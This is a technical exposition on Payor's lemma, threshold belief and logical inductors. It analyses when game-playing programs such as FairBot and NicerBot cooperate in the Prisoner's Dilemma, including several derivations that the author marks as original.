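Agents may require different degrees of confidence before they cooperate. Kumar considers Alice, Bob and Carol, with thresholds a, b and c. Let U be the sentence that all three cooperate, and let e be the largest threshold. Alice's rule is

⊢ B_a(B_e U → U) → Alice cooperates,

and the other two follow the same rule with b and c. If a sentence has a probability above e, it also exceeds the other thresholds. Hence ⊢ B_e(B_e U → U) → U, and Payor's lemma gives ⊢ U. With thresholds of 0.6, 0.8 and 0.95, for example, all three rules would refer to belief above 0.95.

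Kumar gives each agent its own probabilities but uses a single belief operator in the proof. We can reconcile the two as Critch did for different proof systems, by letting B_e U mean that all three agents assign U a probability above e. Necessitation and weak distributivity still hold.

The thresholds can have any values below 1, since the lemma yields a proof of U and hence probability 1. Although confidence is enough to make each agent act, the rules are still premises that the system has to prove. The lemma therefore doesn't cover an agent that has only good evidence about another's code.

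A more serious problem, which neither Demski nor Kumar discusses, is that the rule makes Alice cooperate with a known defector, even though Kumar describes it as formalizing the strategy "I will only cooperate if there are no defectors". Suppose Carol always defects and the system proves this from her code.

1. ⊢ ¬U, because Carol defects.
2. ⊢ ¬B_e U, because U has probability 0.
3. ⊢ B_e U → U, from line 2.
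4. ⊢ B_a(B_e U → U), by necessitation.
5. ⊢ Alice cooperates, from line 4 and her rule.

If the agents used proofs instead of beliefs, Payor could reply that Alice never proves that U is unprovable. With beliefs, she can easily prove that U is improbable, so the counterexample to Löb's theorem also removes the group's protection against defectors.

Payor's rule for two players works somewhat better. With threshold belief, it becomes F ↔ B_t(B_t F → O), where F means that the player cooperates and O means that the opponent does. The earlier proof that two such players cooperate is still valid because it uses only necessitation and weak distributivity. Against DefectBot, O is false, so the rule reduces to F ↔ B_t(¬B_t F).

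If P satisfies the reflection principle, P(F) can't be above t, because P would then be certain that the player defects. It can't be below t either, because P would then be certain that the player cooperates. So P(F) = t, and by the same reasoning ¬B_t F also has probability t. The player defects, but only because this probability is not above t. A program that could only approximate its probabilities might cooperate with DefectBot.

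### Agents that are only likely to cooperate

In the discussion under Kumar's post, a commenter asks what happens if the agents aren't fully reliable. Suppose each agent cooperates with probability above q when its condition holds. For three agents, the chances of defection add up to less than 3(1 − q), so all three cooperate with probability above 3q − 2. This lower bound is 0.7 when q = 0.9, but only 0.1 when q = 0.7. It falls to 0 at q = 2/3, because each agent might defect in a different third of the cases.

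To use the lemma, the commenter replaces U with the sentence W, "U has a probability above w", where w is at most 3q − 2. Each agent's condition is now that it believes B_e W → W strongly enough. If all the conditions hold, each agent is likely to cooperate, so W is true. This gives ⊢ B_e(B_e W → W) → W, and the lemma then gives ⊢ W. The commenter was surprised to get any cooperation in these circumstances, though w might be quite small.

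The argument proves that P assigns U a probability above w, but it does not prove U. Demski replied that the difference is large. If PA proves that the agents cooperate, we can conclude that they do, because we trust PA on such matters. If PA proves only that P assigns cooperation a high probability, we also have to trust P's estimates.

Demski's axioms don't guarantee that P's estimates are good. With only the first two axioms, P could give every sentence probability 1, and W would be true whatever the agents did. The randomized FairBots of Critch and colleagues have a stronger guarantee, because the proof about them concerns the actual chance that each program cooperates. Getting the same guarantee from W would require a separate reason to think that P's probabilities match how often agents like these cooperate.

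### From cooperation to decisions in general

In the November 2025 post *Comparing Payor & Löb*, Demski asks whether Payor's lemma could lead to a general way of making decisions. Löb's theorem already suggests one for agents that reason by proof. An agent that wants x to be true can try to arrange that a proof of x would make x true. If it can prove that it has done so, x follows by Löb's theorem. The general procedure is to search for proofs of what each available action would imply, then take the action with the best implication found.

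Demski objects that, under this procedure, small differences between proof systems can determine whether agents cooperate. It shouldn't matter much whether an agent reasons in PA or PA+1 if it considers both very likely to be sound. Agents that reason with probabilities might be less sensitive to such differences.

Using Payor's lemma, one could instead arrange for *trust* in x to make x true, where trust means believing that x would be true if one believed it. One commenter compares this to an assurance contract, in which people promise to fund a project if enough others do. Signing one is an easier decision than donating unconditionally. The commenter also warns that making x true because one believes it is sensible only if x is good. An agent that does so when x is bad is giving in to a prediction it could have prevented. Two threshold FairBots do this when they defect because they expect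 to.

Critch's rule for groups starts from a known game in which everyone agrees what counts as cooperation. A general procedure would have to find a suitable x by itself, in decision problems nobody had labeled in advance. When □ means provability, Demski could relate a Payor-based search closely to the Löb-based one, but that link fails for probabilities, and he hadn't yet derived a procedure for that case. He also doubted that his attempted analogy generalizes Critch's rule, and he didn't see how any procedure could generalize it unless someone specified which parts of the world are other agents.

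## Logical inductors and their beliefs about themselves

No program can compute the 2013 probability function P, so an agent that is itself a program cannot use it. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes a process that a program can carry out. It gives every sentence a probability on each of an endless series of days. On any one day the probabilities may be incoherent or plainly wrong, but they improve in the long run. Andrew Critch, who proved the bounded Löb theorem, is one of the paper's five authors.

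No such program can satisfy ordinary probability theory's standard of coherence, which requires certainty about every theorem from the start. Suppose the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. Then "1 + 1 = 2" implies that it is, so coherent probabilities must make the claim about the digit at least as probable as 1 + 1 = 2, even if nobody has calculated the digit.

### Sentences as shares

Each sentence x has an imaginary share worth $1 if x is true and nothing if x is false. On day n, the process sets a price P_n(x) between 0 and 1 for every sentence, and it must buy or sell shares at that price. We read a price of 0.75 as a probability of 75%.

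A *deductive process* proves theorems. D_n is the finite set of sentences it has proved by day n. For example, D_n could contain every theorem of PA that has a proof of at most n characters.

Each day, a *trader* specifies how many shares of each sentence to buy or sell. Its orders may depend on all prices up to and including that day's, but only continuously, so a tiny change in a price cannot cause a jump in an order. A trader is *efficient* if a program can write out its strategy for day n in time polynomial in n.

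Many shares never pay out, because PA neither proves nor refutes their sentences. We therefore value a trader's holdings in every *plausible world*. A world plausible on day n assigns true or false to every sentence, obeys the rules for "and", "or" and "not", and makes everything in D_n true. A trader *exploits* the market if its net worth, over all days and all worlds plausible on those days, is bounded below but not above.

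A market meets the *logical induction criterion* if no efficient trader exploits it relative to the deductive process. A computable market that meets this criterion is a *logical inductor*.

Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" is 50 cents every day, and a trader buys one share a day. If the deductive process proves the sentence on day 10, the trader's net worth never falls below −$4.50 and after that day grows by 50 cents a day forever, so this market is not a logical inductor.

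A trader can also profit without knowing which sentences are true. Suppose PA proves "x or y" but proves neither x nor y. Ten shares of x at 20 cents and ten of y at 30 cents cost $5. Once "x or y" is in D_n, the shares are worth at least $10 in every plausible world. If the prices don't change, the trader can repeat the purchase and exploit the market.

The logical induction criterion uses a weaker form of the Dutch book argument, which says that incoherent agents accept bets that are sure to lose them money. The criterion considers only bets that an efficient program can find, and it allows losses as long as they are bounded.

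### An algorithm that meets the criterion

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a logical inductor exists for every deductive process by giving an algorithm. Each day it does the following:

1. It takes the next trader from a list that contains every efficient trader, and adds it to those already trading. To make the list, it pairs every program with every polynomial. If a program hasn't produced a valid strategy within the number of steps its polynomial allows, that trader does nothing that day.
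2. For each trader and each whole number b, it makes a copy with a budget of b dollars. It scales down the copy's orders so that the copy can't lose more than b dollars in any plausible world.
3. It multiplies the orders of trader k's copy with budget b by 2^(−k−b) and adds up all the orders. The result is a single pooled trader.
4. It searches for prices at which the pooled trader makes a profit of at most 2^(−n) dollars in any world.

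After the scaling in step 3, the budgets total $2. If an efficient trader exploited the market, one of its copies would too. The pool contains a fixed fraction of that copy's orders, and the other copies can lose at most $2 in total, so the pool would also exploit the market. But by step 4, the pool's total profit over all days is at most $1. Therefore no efficient trader exploits the market.

In step 4, the orders depend on the prices and the prices on the orders, but Brouwer's fixed-point theorem shows that suitable prices exist. Starting from any list of prices for the sentences that the pool trades, we can raise or lower each price by the number of shares the pool would buy or sell, stopping at 0 and 1. Since the orders vary continuously with the prices, this adjustment leaves some list of prices unchanged. At those prices, the pool buys only shares that cost $1 and sells only shares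 that cost nothing, so it can't make a profit. These prices may be irrational, so the algorithm tries lists of rational prices until it finds one close enough.

This search is extremely slow because, for each list of prices, the algorithm checks every combination of truth values for the traded sentences. A hundred sentences have about 10³⁰ combinations. Garrabrant and colleagues give no overall runtime, because it depends on the order in which the algorithm lists the traders and the rational numbers. They call the runtime "abysmal" and do not intend logical inductors for practical use.

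No program can calculate how long prices take to become accurate. Suppose a program could calculate, for every theorem x and every ε > 0, a day after which the price of x stays above 1 − ε. We could then decide whether PA proves a given sentence x by running two searches at once, one for a proof of x and the other, over smaller and smaller values of ε, for a price of x at or below 1 − ε after the calculated day. If PA proves x, only the first search can succeed. If it doesn't, the price of x tends to a limit below 1, so the second search succeeds. This is impossible because no program can decide provability in PA for every sentence.

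### What the prices learn

If PA is consistent, the theorems below hold for every logical inductor whose deductive process eventually proves all theorems of PA and nothing else. Most concern an *efficient list*, a sequence of sentences x₁, x₂, … such that one program can write out each x_n in time polynomial in n. Finding out whether x_n is true may take far longer.

The price of each sentence converges. If a price kept swinging between 40 and 60 cents, a trader that never held more than one share could buy at 40, sell at 60 and gain 20 cents each time. The limits are also coherent, with probability 1 for theorems of PA and 0 for sentences that PA refutes.

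If PA neither proves nor refutes a sentence, such as "PA is consistent", the probability a logical inductor assigns to it converges to a limit strictly between 0 and 1. Yet for each k, the probability of "no proof of 0 = 1 has at most k characters" tends to 1. The limits therefore violate the Gaifman condition, as the 2013 assignments do. Garrabrant and colleagues point out that no computable process can approach coherent probabilities that satisfy this condition.

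By *provability induction*, if every sentence in an efficient list is a theorem, P_n(x_n) tends to 1. For example, let x_n be "no proof of 0 = 1 has at most 2ⁿ characters". PA proves each of these sentences, but by Pudlák's lower bound, any proof for n = 100 has more than 10²⁶ characters, if we ignore constants. The example deductive process would need more than 10²⁶ days to find one. Prices rise before the proofs are found because otherwise a trader could keep profiting by buying underpriced shares and waiting for each proof before buying more. But the theorem doesn't guarantee that P₁₀₀(x₁₀₀) is already close to 1.

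The prices also come to reflect provable relations between two efficient lists. If PA proves x_n → y_n for every n, then P_n(x_n) exceeds P_n(y_n) by at most an error that tends to 0. This is close to the weak distributivity that Payor's lemma needs for threshold belief, but doesn't guarantee it. With a threshold of 0.9, the price of x_n could be 0.9001 while that of y_n is 0.8999.

*Recurring unbiasedness* applies to lists of sentences, each of which PA can prove or refute. The average difference between P_n(x_n) and the truth value of x_n (1 for true, 0 for false) comes arbitrarily close to 0 again and again, and if it converges, it converges to 0. The same holds for a weighted average if the weights lie between 0 and 1, have an infinite sum, and come from an efficient rule that depends continuously on the prices. For instance, the rule can give weight only to days when the price is near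 80%. If the proportion of true sentences on those days converges, it converges to about 80%.

The average error need not converge. Garrabrant and colleagues describe a list of sentences divided into runs of length 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, where an unpredictable digit of π determines whether all the sentences in a run are true or all are false. A price of 50% is then reasonable for each sentence. But each run makes up about 90% of the list so far, so the fraction of true sentences is at least 90% after a true run and at most about 10% after a false one. Another theorem rules out such swings if the weights select sentences far enough apart for an efficient program to settle each one before the market prices the next. The average error then converges to 0.

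### Prices of sentences about prices

Since a program computes the prices, "P_n(x) > 0.7" is a sentence of arithmetic, which PA can prove or refute with a proof that traces the program's computation. The inductor assigns this sentence a price on day n, before the deductive process has settled it.

The *introspection* theorem describes these prices. Let x₁, x₂, … be an efficient list and let a and b be two bounds, which may also change from day to day with the prices. For any efficiently computable margins δ_n > 0 that tend to 0, there are errors ε_n > 0 that also tend to 0, such that for every n:

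- if a + δ_n < P_n(x_n) < b − δ_n, then P_n("a < P_n(x_n) < b") > 1 − ε_n;
- if P_n(x_n) is at most a − δ_n or at least b + δ_n, then P_n("a < P_n(x_n) < b") < ε_n.

For example, if P_n(x_n) is always 0.75, the price of "P_n(x_n) is between 0.7 and 0.8" tends to 1. In such a case, the 2013 reflection principle requires a probability of exactly 1, for every sentence. An inductor only approaches 1, and the theorem doesn't cover cases where P_n(x_n) is within δ_n of a bound.

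Sentences that refer to their own price make this gap necessary. Choose a rational q strictly between 0 and 1. By the diagonal lemma, there is an efficient list L₁, L₂, … such that, for each n,

⊢ L_n ↔ P_n(L_n) < q.

Each L_n is true exactly when its own price on day n is below q. Let ε be any small positive number.

1. Suppose P_n(L_n) is below q − ε on infinitely many days. On each of them L_n is true, so a trader can buy a share for less than q that will be worth $1. It gains more than 1 − q.
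2. Suppose instead that P_n(L_n) is above q + ε on infinitely many days. On each of them L_n is false, so a trader can sell a share for more than q and never has to pay anything out. It gains more than q.
3. In both cases, the trader can wait for the deductive process to settle one sentence before it trades in another. Its possible losses then have a limit, but its gains don't, so it exploits the market.
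4. A logical inductor allows neither case. From some day on, P_n(L_n) therefore stays within ε of q. Since ε can be as small as we like, P_n(L_n) tends to q.

To make its orders continuous, the trader in line 1 buys nothing at q − ε/2 and gradually increases its order to a full share as the price falls to q − ε. The trader in line 2 does the same with its sales as the price rises from q + ε/2 to q + ε. If q = 0.8, a buyer at a price of 0.7 makes 30 cents per share, and a seller at 0.9 makes 90 cents.

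A trader that bought at every price below 0.8 and sold at 0.8 or above would always profit, but it would switch abruptly from buying to selling at 0.8. If the rules allowed such a trader, no price would balance the market. A continuous trader might buy one share at 0.79, sell one at 0.81, and make smaller trades in between. At some price in that range, it doesn't trade.

L_n is true if its price on day n, P_n(L_n), ends up slightly below 0.8, and false otherwise. By recurring unbiasedness, if the proportion of true sentences in the list converges, it converges to 80%. In the 2013 logic, the sentence H had probability exactly 0.3 and was therefore false, whereas each L_n has its own truth value. The price of L_n moves to 0 or 1 after day n, as the calculation of P_n(L_n) determines whether L_n is true.

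### Trust in later prices

An inductor's prices also agree, in the limit, with its expectations of its later prices. Let f(n) be a day after day n that a program can calculate in time polynomial in f(n). The difference between P_n(x_n) and the expected value of P_f(n)(x_n) on day n tends to 0 as n grows. For instance, if the price of x_n on day 2n is always 0.9, its price on day n tends to 0.9.

Roughly, the *self-trust* theorem is that today's probability of x_n, conditional on its later price being above p, is at least p, even when today's price of x_n is low. For the exact statement, let r_n be 0 if the later price is at most p, and let it rise steadily to 1 as the later price rises to p + δ_n, where δ_n is a positive margin. The expected value of r_n times the truth value of x_n is then at least p times the expected value of r_n, up to an error that tends to 0. If today's prices make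 a later price above p very unlikely, both sides are close to 0, and we learn little from the theorem.

The theorem would be false with a sharp cutoff in place of r_n. Let x_n be "the price of this sentence on day f(n) is below 0.5". If the later price is 0.5 or more, x_n is false, so its probability conditional on such a price should be 0 rather than 0.5. The gradual rise of r_n avoids this problem because the inductor expects any excess over 0.5 to be so small that r_n stays near 0.

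PA lacks the corresponding form of self-trust, since it proves □x → x only when it proves x. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) derives a similar conflict for logics of belief. If a logic includes both Löb's theorem for an agent's beliefs and the axiom that those beliefs are consistent, it proves that the agent believes a contradiction. The argument is much like the one that ruled out Löb's theorem for threshold belief. One could drop the consistency axiom, but the paper points out that the logic would then only describe agents who sometimes contradict themselves, and would no longer set a standard for correct reasoning.

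Logical inductors avoid the conflict because Löb's theorem also fails for their prices. The earlier counterexample applies because the price of 0 = 1 tends to 0, and on any day when the price is low, PA can prove that it is low, since the price can be computed by running the algorithm.

*A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), a shorter presentation by the same five authors, says that logical inductors "place strong trust in their own reasoning process". This trust doesn't make the prices reliable on any particular day. FairBot's protection against defectors, by contrast, applies to every proof it finds, as long as its proof system is sound.

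Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a logical inductor is still a logical inductor if its prices are changed on finitely many days. If every price on day 23 were set to 0, including the price of 1 + 1 = 2, the market would still meet the logical induction criterion. The same is true if all prices are 0 for the first trillion days.

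## FairBot built on a logical inductor

An inductor FairBot plays one match on each day of a logical inductor. On day n, it cooperates if P_n prices its opponent's cooperation above a fixed threshold t, such as 0.9, and defects otherwise. This is the threshold FairBot with the 2013 function P replaced by prices that a program can calculate. Very little has been published about such agents, so most of the derivations below apply the theorems of Garrabrant and colleagues to cases they don't discuss.

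### Prices that make themselves true

Suppose two copies use the same inductor, and let x_n be the sentence that they cooperate in round n. Then

x_n ↔ P_n(x_n) > t.

If the price of x_n is clearly above t but clearly below 1 on infinitely many days, a trader can buy shares on those days, and all of them pay out. If the price is clearly above 0 but below t on infinitely many days, a trader can sell shares that never pay out. A logical inductor allows neither, so after some day, every price is close to 0, t or 1. The 2013 logic allowed the same three values.

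The logical induction criterion allows either 0 or 1. Different inductors price self-fulfilling sentences differently, and in the usual algorithm the result depends on how traders are listed and weighted. *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* describes an inductor in which one trader starts with most of the wealth and can permanently fix what an agent does. The same construction can fix what FairBot does.

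Let t = 0.9, and suppose the deductive process outputs each round's outcome after that day's prices are set and before the next day's are set. In the usual algorithm, the traders can lose at most $2 in total. We add one wealthy trader, which buys 100 shares of x_n at any price up to 0.95 and gradually fewer above that, down to none at 0.96.

1. Suppose the wealthy trader hasn't lost money in earlier rounds, and the price of x_n is at most 0.95. In a world where x_n is true, the wealthy trader gains at least $5.
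2. The algorithm chooses prices at which all the traders together never gain more than $1. The others must therefore have lost at least $4 in that world, which is impossible.
3. So the price is above 0.95, and both FairBots cooperate.
4. Any shares the wealthy trader bought pay out, so it hasn't lost money by the next round either, and the argument repeats.

The two FairBots cooperate in every round. The market is still a logical inductor, because the wealthy trader can lose at most $100 in any plausible world, and the proof that no efficient trader exploits the market requires only that this loss be bounded.

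Suppose a wealthy seller replaces the wealthy buyer, selling 100 shares at any price down to 0.05 and gradually fewer below that. By the same argument, the price stays below 0.05, so both FairBots defect in every round and the seller never has to pay out. If the deductive process takes longer to announce outcomes, a wealthy trader can still control the price this way on a sparser series of rounds.

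The two players might also use different inductors, one with the wealthy buyer and the other with the wealthy seller. At first, the player whose inductor has the buyer cooperates and the other defects. The buyer pays about 95 cents per share for cooperation that doesn't happen, and the seller receives about 5 cents per share and then owes $1 on each. Both lose money, so they can't both continue forever, but the logical induction criterion doesn't determine which one stops.

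### An opponent that holds the price at 95%

FairBot was protected against defectors because its proof system was sound, and prices give no guarantee that strong. For example, an opponent might cooperate in round n exactly when the price of its own cooperation is below q. The statement that it cooperates is then the self-referring sentence L_n from the theory of logical inductors, so the price of that statement tends to q.

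Let t = 0.9 and q = 0.95. The price eventually stays above 0.9, so from then on FairBot always cooperates. If the proportion of rounds in which the opponent cooperates converges, it converges to 95%, and in the other 5% the opponent defects while FairBot cooperates. On average, FairBot then earns 1.9 and the opponent 2.05. The opponent does better with a q just above t, which brings its average close to 2.1 and FairBot's close to 1.8. It does worse with q below t. At q = 0.85, FairBot eventually always defects and earns 2.7 on average, while the opponent earns 0.15.

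If q equals t, FairBot cooperates only when the price is above 0.9, which is when the opponent defects. The opponent therefore exploits FairBot every time FairBot cooperates, though this happens in at most about 10% of rounds if the proportions converge. An efficient trader can't profit from this pattern because the price stays too close to 0.9.

Recurring unbiasedness limits such losses against any opponent, but only in rounds where the price is clearly above t. The average price in those rounds is above 0.9, so if the proportion in which the opponent cooperates converges, its limit is at least 90%. If the proportion doesn't converge, it still repeatedly comes close to 90% or exceeds it, but it can be far lower in between.

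This is possible because an opponent can defect in long runs. Suppose t = 0.8 and the opponent's moves come in runs of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, as in the earlier example. The opponent defects throughout a run if that run's digit of π, which no efficient trader can predict, is 7, and otherwise cooperates. The price of the opponent's cooperation then tends to 90%, so FairBot eventually cooperates in every run. At the end of a later run of defection, FairBot's average payoff is at most about 0.2, when always defecting would have earned it at least 1.

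The theorem that rules out such swings applies only if an efficient program can settle each sentence before the market prices the next. Settling a round requires recalculating the inductor's prices, which takes an extremely long time, so the theorem covers only series whose rounds are extremely far apart.

The probability that the inductor assigns to DefectBot cooperating tends to 0, so FairBot cooperates with DefectBot in only finitely many rounds, though the logical induction criterion does not bound how many.

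### Cooperating slightly more often than the opponent

*Prediction Based Robust Cooperation*, a post from 2017 or earlier, mentions NicerBot, an alternative to FairBot that cooperates with a probability ε higher than the probability it assigns to its opponent cooperating. Two NicerBots can't both expect defection, because each cooperates more often than it expects the other to, and they can only settle at cooperating with probability 1.

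The post lists several drawbacks of NicerBot: it isn't a best response to itself, it has no obvious counterpart to PrudentBot, and it doesn't look like something a general decision theory would recommend. With the payoffs used here, an opponent that cooperates with probability 1 − ε gets NicerBot to cooperate for certain and earns 2 + ε on average, while DefectBot earns 1 + 2ε.

The post discusses NicerBot for reflective oracles, where programs can act at random. An inductor agent doesn't need randomness, because it can predict itself instead. In one of several such algorithms that Scott Garrabrant has described, a program goes left if it assigns a probability below p to going left, and otherwise goes right. The sentence "the program goes left" behaves like L_n, so no efficient trader can predict when the program will go left, and if the proportion of rounds in which it does so converges,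 it converges to p.

Applied to NicerBot, this gives the following rule. Let a_n and b_n be the sentences that the first and second player cooperate in round n. The first player cooperates if P_n(a_n) < P_n(b_n) + ε, and the second if P_n(b_n) < P_n(a_n) + ε. They always end up cooperating if they use the same inductor, whatever its traders:

1. Suppose P_n(a_n) exceeds P_n(b_n) by more than ε/2 on infinitely many days.
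2. On those days the second player cooperates, because the price of its own cooperation is the lower of the two. So b_n is true, and its price is below 1 − ε/2.
3. A trader that buys b_n on such days, waiting for each outcome before buying again, gains more than ε/2 each time and exploits the market.
4. So from some round on, P_n(a_n) exceeds P_n(b_n) by at most ε/2, and the first player always cooperates. The same argument with the roles exchanged covers the second.

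The wealthy seller that kept two FairBots defecting would lose money here. Against DefectBot, the price of NicerBot's cooperation tends to ε, so DefectBot exploits it in about a fraction ε of rounds if that proportion converges. NicerBot may also fail to cooperate with the inductor FairBot. If the price of FairBot's cooperation is near 0, NicerBot cooperates with a frequency of only ε, which is too low to make FairBot cooperate.

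The proof fails if the two players use different inductors, because the second player's action in step 2 then depends on the other inductor's prices. *Prediction Based Robust Cooperation* lists well-motivated inductor agents that cooperate through their predictions as future work. As of October 2026, no published theorem appears to guarantee cooperation between FairBots built on logical inductors, whether or not they share an inductor.

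The post's own proposal gives each player an accurate prediction as a string of C's and D's. The first letter is the opponent's move, the second is the opponent's prediction of the player's move, and so on. ProbabilisticFairBot copies the first letter, and cooperates if the string is empty. To compute the outcome, we give one player an empty string, give its move to the other player as a prediction, and continue back and forth. Two ProbabilisticFairBots produce CCCC… and cooperate. If they defected on the empty string, they would produce DDDD…, and those predictions would be accurate too. The move on an empty string thus selects one of several self-fulfilling outcomes, whereas in a logical inductor the traders determine which one occurs. A more complicated program in the post, ProbabilisticPrudentBot, cooperates with itself and with ProbabilisticFairBot and defects against CooperateBot.

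A commenter doubts that this helps real agents, which have no device to supply the predictions. They would have to calculate the limits of these strings themselves, and guard against an opponent that copies its prediction when the string is finite but defects when it is infinite. To do this, they would need a proof that the opponent follows the scheme. Two agents looking for such proofs about each other would again be relying on Löbian cooperation, and the commenter says they might as well use it to cooperate directly.

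### Why exploration leads to defection

FairBot follows a fixed rule. An agent could instead use an inductor to estimate the payoff of each action and take the action with the highest estimate, but its estimates for actions it never takes may be unreliable. *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* illustrates this with an agent that can take either $5 or $10. A wealthy trader bets that the agent will get nothing if it takes the $10. The agent believes this and takes the $5, which cancels the bet. The trader loses nothing and can repeat the bet every round, so the agent takes $5 forever.

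The usual remedy is to make the agent explore by occasionally taking actions that look bad. In another of Garrabrant's self-prediction algorithms, the agent takes an action whenever it assigns a probability below ε to taking it. It then tries every action in about a fraction ε of rounds, and a trader that bets wrongly about the result loses money. Shrinking ε to 0 at a rate that is quick to compute doesn't work, because a wealthy trader can concentrate on a sparse set of days when exploration is very unlikely. But the agent can explore in a vanishing fraction of rounds overall if it still explores infinitely often within every set of days that is quick to compute.

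In the Prisoner's Dilemma, exploration has a worse effect. Suppose the opponent is about as powerful as the agent and tries to imitate it, cooperating when it predicts that the agent will cooperate. The opponent can't predict when the agent will explore. If the opponent cooperates with probability r in those rounds, the agent earns 2r on average from cooperating and 1 + 2r from defecting. Defection looks better by 1 whatever r is, so the agent learns to defect. The opponent learns to expect this and defects too, but the agent never sees a connection between its choice and the opponent's.

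If the opponent were powerful enough to predict the agent's exploration, it would cooperate when the agent explored cooperation and defect when the agent explored defection. The agent would then earn 2 from cooperating and 1 from defecting, so it would learn to cooperate. The obstacle is therefore that the opponent cannot predict the agent's experiments.

If two inductor FairBots defect because they expect to, exploration doesn't lead them to settle on cooperation either. If each also cooperates at unpredictable times in 1% of rounds, the probability assigned to cooperation rises from about 0 to about 1%, still far below the 90% threshold.

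*Logical Inductors Converge to Correlated Equilibria (Kinda)* presents Appel's general result that when such payoff-maximizing agents are of similar strength and play a game repeatedly, the long-run frequencies of their joint outcomes approach the correlated equilibria of the one-shot game. A *correlated equilibrium* is a probability distribution over joint outcomes in which no player, on learning which action the distribution assigns to them, would gain by switching to another. Every Nash equilibrium is a correlated equilibrium, but a correlated equilibrium can also coordinate the players' actions, as a traffic light does when it signals one driver to stop and the other to go.

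The proof adapts an argument from 1997 about players who learn from each other's past moves. It groups the rounds by the inductor's prices for the joint outcomes. Within each group, the frequencies of the outcomes approximately match the prices, because an inductor's prices are well calibrated. An action that the player keeps taking must be a best response to those prices. If an action is a best response to each of several beliefs, it is also a best response to any mixture of them. The action is therefore a best response to the overall frequencies in the rounds when the player takes it.

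The word "kinda" in the title covers two qualifications. The frequencies may not converge, in which case the proof applies to each value they approach along some sequence of rounds. More importantly, the proof assumes "no subjective dependencies", meaning that in the limit, a player's own move gives it no information about the other players' moves. This assumption can fail when one player is powerful enough to predict the other's best action.

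Defection is always the better reply in the Prisoner's Dilemma, so mutual defection is its only correlated equilibrium. Inductor agents therefore end up defecting when Appel's conditions hold. Cooperation between payoff-maximizing agents requires the kind of dependency that the theorem excludes. A reader asked whether anyone had proved that the theorem's assumption holds in interesting cases, such as perfectly symmetric players, but the page shows no reply. The assumption fails for two exact copies that share an inductor and explore in the same rounds, because each copy's move then reveals the other's.

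The post also sketches, without proof, how traders' initial wealth might determine which equilibrium two agents reach. In the game of Chicken, two drivers head toward each other. Each prefers to go straight while the other swerves, but they crash if neither swerves. Suppose a wealthy trader in one driver's inductor makes swerving look bad on even days, and a wealthy trader in the other's makes it look bad on odd days. Each driver learns to swerve on the days when the other goes straight. The pattern probably continues after the traders run out of money, because a driver that explores going straight on a day when it usually swerves will crash.

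### Confidence that tends to one, but not too fast

Hobson ended *Yet More Modal Combat* by asking whether two inductor agents could cooperate if the probability of cooperation "tends to one, but not too fast". His bot with two proof systems defects against opponents that a weak system can prove to be cooperative. For an inductor agent, a probability that approaches 1 very quickly could take the place of the weak system's proof.

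No program can check in round n whether a price will tend to 1, so the idea needs a rule that a program can apply in each round. One such rule is to cooperate in round n if the price of the opponent's cooperation is above t but below 1 − 2^(−n). The following analysis of this rule is not Hobson's.

The rule works as intended against CooperateBot. PA proves that CooperateBot cooperates in round n with a proof whose length grows only like lg n, so the sentence is in D_n once n is large. Suppose a trader buys 4ⁿ shares of the sentence on each such day. It can't lose, because the sentence is already proved and no share costs more than $1. The market can't be exploited, so the trader's total gain must stay below some limit K. The price is then at least 1 − K/4ⁿ, which is above 1 − 2^(−n) for large n, and the agent defects.

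Two copies of the agent can still cooperate, because no theorem settles their actions before the round's prices are set. If the price of their cooperation stays clearly above t, they defect only in rounds where that price reaches 1 − 2^(−n). A trader can sell one share of their cooperation in those rounds, and gradually less at lower prices, stopping at 1 − 2 × 2^(−n). If the copies cooperate, the trader loses at most 2 × 2^(−n) dollars that round, and so at most $2 over all rounds. If they defect, it gains nearly $1. The trader would exploit the market if they defected infinitely often, and a logical inductor can't be exploited this way, so they defect only finitely often.

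A wealthy buyer that starts buying in round 5 keeps the price above 0.95, as it did for FairBot. With a wealthy seller, two copies of this agent again defect in every round. The opponent that holds its price at 0.95 can exploit this agent too. The argument also doesn't show that this agent cooperates with the inductor FairBot, because FairBot doesn't start defecting when the price of its own cooperation gets close to 1.

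### Payor's rule with prices

For threshold belief, Payor's lemma ruled out the outcome where two programs defect because they expect to defect. To try the same approach with a logical inductor, let x_n again be the sentence that both copies cooperate in round n, and let y_n be the sentence "if P_n(x_n) > t, then x_n". Each copy cooperates if P_n(y_n) > t. The calculations in the rest of this part are not from the literature.

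1. Suppose P_n(x_n) is below t − ε on infinitely many days. By the introspection theorem, the price of "P_n(x_n) > t" tends to 0 on those days, so the price of y_n tends to 1.
2. The copies therefore cooperate on all but finitely many of those days. A trader can buy x_n for less than t − ε and receive $1, so it exploits the market.
3. Suppose instead that P_n(x_n) is above t + ε on infinitely many days. Since x_n implies y_n, the price of y_n is also above t once the inductor's error is small enough. The copies cooperate, and the price of x_n tends to 1 on those days.

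Prices near 0 are now impossible regardless of the traders, but prices may still hover at t. The copies defect if P_n(x_n) is slightly above t while P_n(y_n) is at or slightly below it. These prices are incoherent, but the criterion allows errors this small. If the prices always hovered at t and the proportion of cooperative rounds converged, unbiasedness would require the copies to cooperate in a fraction t of rounds. The 2013 logic also left this possibility open when P wasn't certain that it obeyed the rules of probability.

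We can close the gap by changing the agents instead of the inductor, so that each copy cooperates if either P_n(x_n) or P_n(y_n) is above t. PA can then prove every y_n directly from the code, because both copies cooperate whenever P_n(x_n) is above t. By provability induction, P_n(y_n) tends to 1, so from some round on the copies always cooperate. This also works for players with different inductors and thresholds, if y_n is the statement that x_n is true whenever both players assign it a probability above their own thresholds.

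The agents with this guarantee also cooperate with DefectBot, a serious weakness they share with the rule for groups with threshold belief. Against DefectBot, the price of x_n tends to 0, which makes y_n trivially true from some round on, so the agent cooperates in all but finitely many rounds and earns 0 in each of them.

Payor's rule for two players does only a little better. Let F_n be "the player cooperates in round n" and O_n be "the opponent cooperates in round n". The player cooperates if P_n assigns probability above t to the sentence "if P_n(F_n) > t, then O_n". Against DefectBot, this sentence is equivalent to "P_n(F_n) is at most t".

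- If P_n(F_n) were clearly below t on infinitely many days, the inductor would be almost certain of that sentence, and the player would cooperate. A trader could profit by buying F_n.
- If P_n(F_n) were clearly above t on infinitely many days, the player would defect, and a trader could profit by selling F_n.

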